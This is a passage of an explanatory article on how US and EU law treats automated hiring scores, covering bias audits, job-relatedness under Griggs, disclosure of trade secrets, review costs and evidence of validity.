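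California's rules require a fuller explanation but apply in fewer cases. They cover only businesses above certain size thresholds, and only when the software substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a reviewer understands the score, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. If the support firm's recruiters read only the top 100 applications, the other 900 applicants would probably be covered, because nobody reviewed their rejections.

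California also comes closest to requiring that a score work. Employers must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it solely to assess ability to do the job and it "works for that purpose" without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exemption should be able to show a regulator some evidence of validity if asked. The exemption's effect will depend largely on what counts as working. If a regulator accepted agreement with recruiters' past choices as proof, it would exempt tools that had never been checked against anyone's job performance.

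### When an employer has to show that a score works

The bias audit New York requires compares how often people of each sex and ethnic group pass. If 40% of men and 38% of women pass, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95. The calculation doesn't measure whether the people who passed could do the job. A validity study of a hiring tool with that ratio could find a strong relationship between scores and performance or none at all.

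American law sometimes requires employers to show that a hiring requirement is related to the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that either was related to the work. Congress later wrote the principle into the Civil Rights Act. If a plaintiff shows that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

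Because of the order of these steps, a useless score can escape scrutiny. Suppose the support firm has 500 male and 500 female applicants and is choosing between two scores. The first has a validity of zero and selects 50 men and 50 women. The second has a validity of 0.4 and selects 60 men and 40 women, or 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The women's selection rate under the second score is 0.67 of the men's, below the four-fifths that American regulators have traditionally used as a warning sign, so the firm may have to defend that score. Nobody can make the firm defend the first score under this law, even though choosing it means 3.5 fewer resolved problems per worker per day. Federal guidelines from 1978 encouraged employers to use valid methods but required no validity study where a method had no adverse impact.

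Job-relatedness is also a lower standard than serving the employer well. An employer can defend a test by showing that it correlates with supervisors' ratings or that it samples important parts of the work. A score could meet that standard and still diverge from the employer's goals, for instance if supervisors overlook staff who resolve customers' problems on the first call.

Courts may less often ask what a hiring score predicts if plaintiffs can bring fewer claims over differences between groups. In June 2026 the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that federal guidelines on unintentional discrimination conflict with the Civil Rights Act. Mills reports that the attorneys general of 14 states replied in September that claims of unintentional discrimination remain valid under federal and state law. Texas's AI law already requires proof of intent.

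An employer can find this out without a right to an explanation by asking the vendor for evidence before it signs a contract. After signing, it may have little recourse. Epstein Becker Green warn that some contracts limit the vendor's liability and disclaim any promise that the product complies with the law.

### The case against disclosure

Vendors argue that explaining a score would let competitors copy their product, and SCHUFA withheld its weights for this reason. A competitor who obtained a vendor's full model could copy years of work, but a counterfactual about one applicant reveals very little of a complex model, though a competitor could learn more by collecting thousands of them. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against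 the individual's. It also held that national law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

Cost is the main objection in the United States. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that some of Colorado's draft requirements are infeasible and that the state has published no estimate of their cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have asked the state for stronger rules.

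The time needed for reviews would depend mostly on how many people ask for one. If 5% of the support firm's 900 rejected applicants did so, and each review took 20 minutes, the firm would spend 15 hours on them, which is modest for filling 100 jobs. At the same rate, a company that rejects 100,000 people a year would spend nearly 1,700 hours. It could reasonably object to reviewing complaints that contain no new facts, since these would rarely change the decision.

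Employers also worry that applicants will use explanations to game the score, as they could with the knockout question that penalised knowledge of Rust. The risk is greatest for wording and self-description, which applicants can change quickly, and small for facts that the employer verifies, such as a licence.

All three objections apply much less to evidence of validity. The support firm could publish how many more problems the higher scorers among 2,000 past hires went on to resolve. A competitor couldn't rebuild the model from that figure, and an applicant couldn't use it to raise her score. One study would also cost far less than thousands of individual explanations. The study would not help an applicant whose résumé the software had misread, so she would still need a way to correct the error.

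Employers may also avoid producing such evidence because they might have to hand it over in a lawsuit. A study showing that a score predicts nothing would be awkward to explain in court, and the May ruling in the Workday case suggests that lawyers could keep only part of it confidential. American discrimination law gives employers little reason to run such a study unless the score also produces a difference between protected groups.
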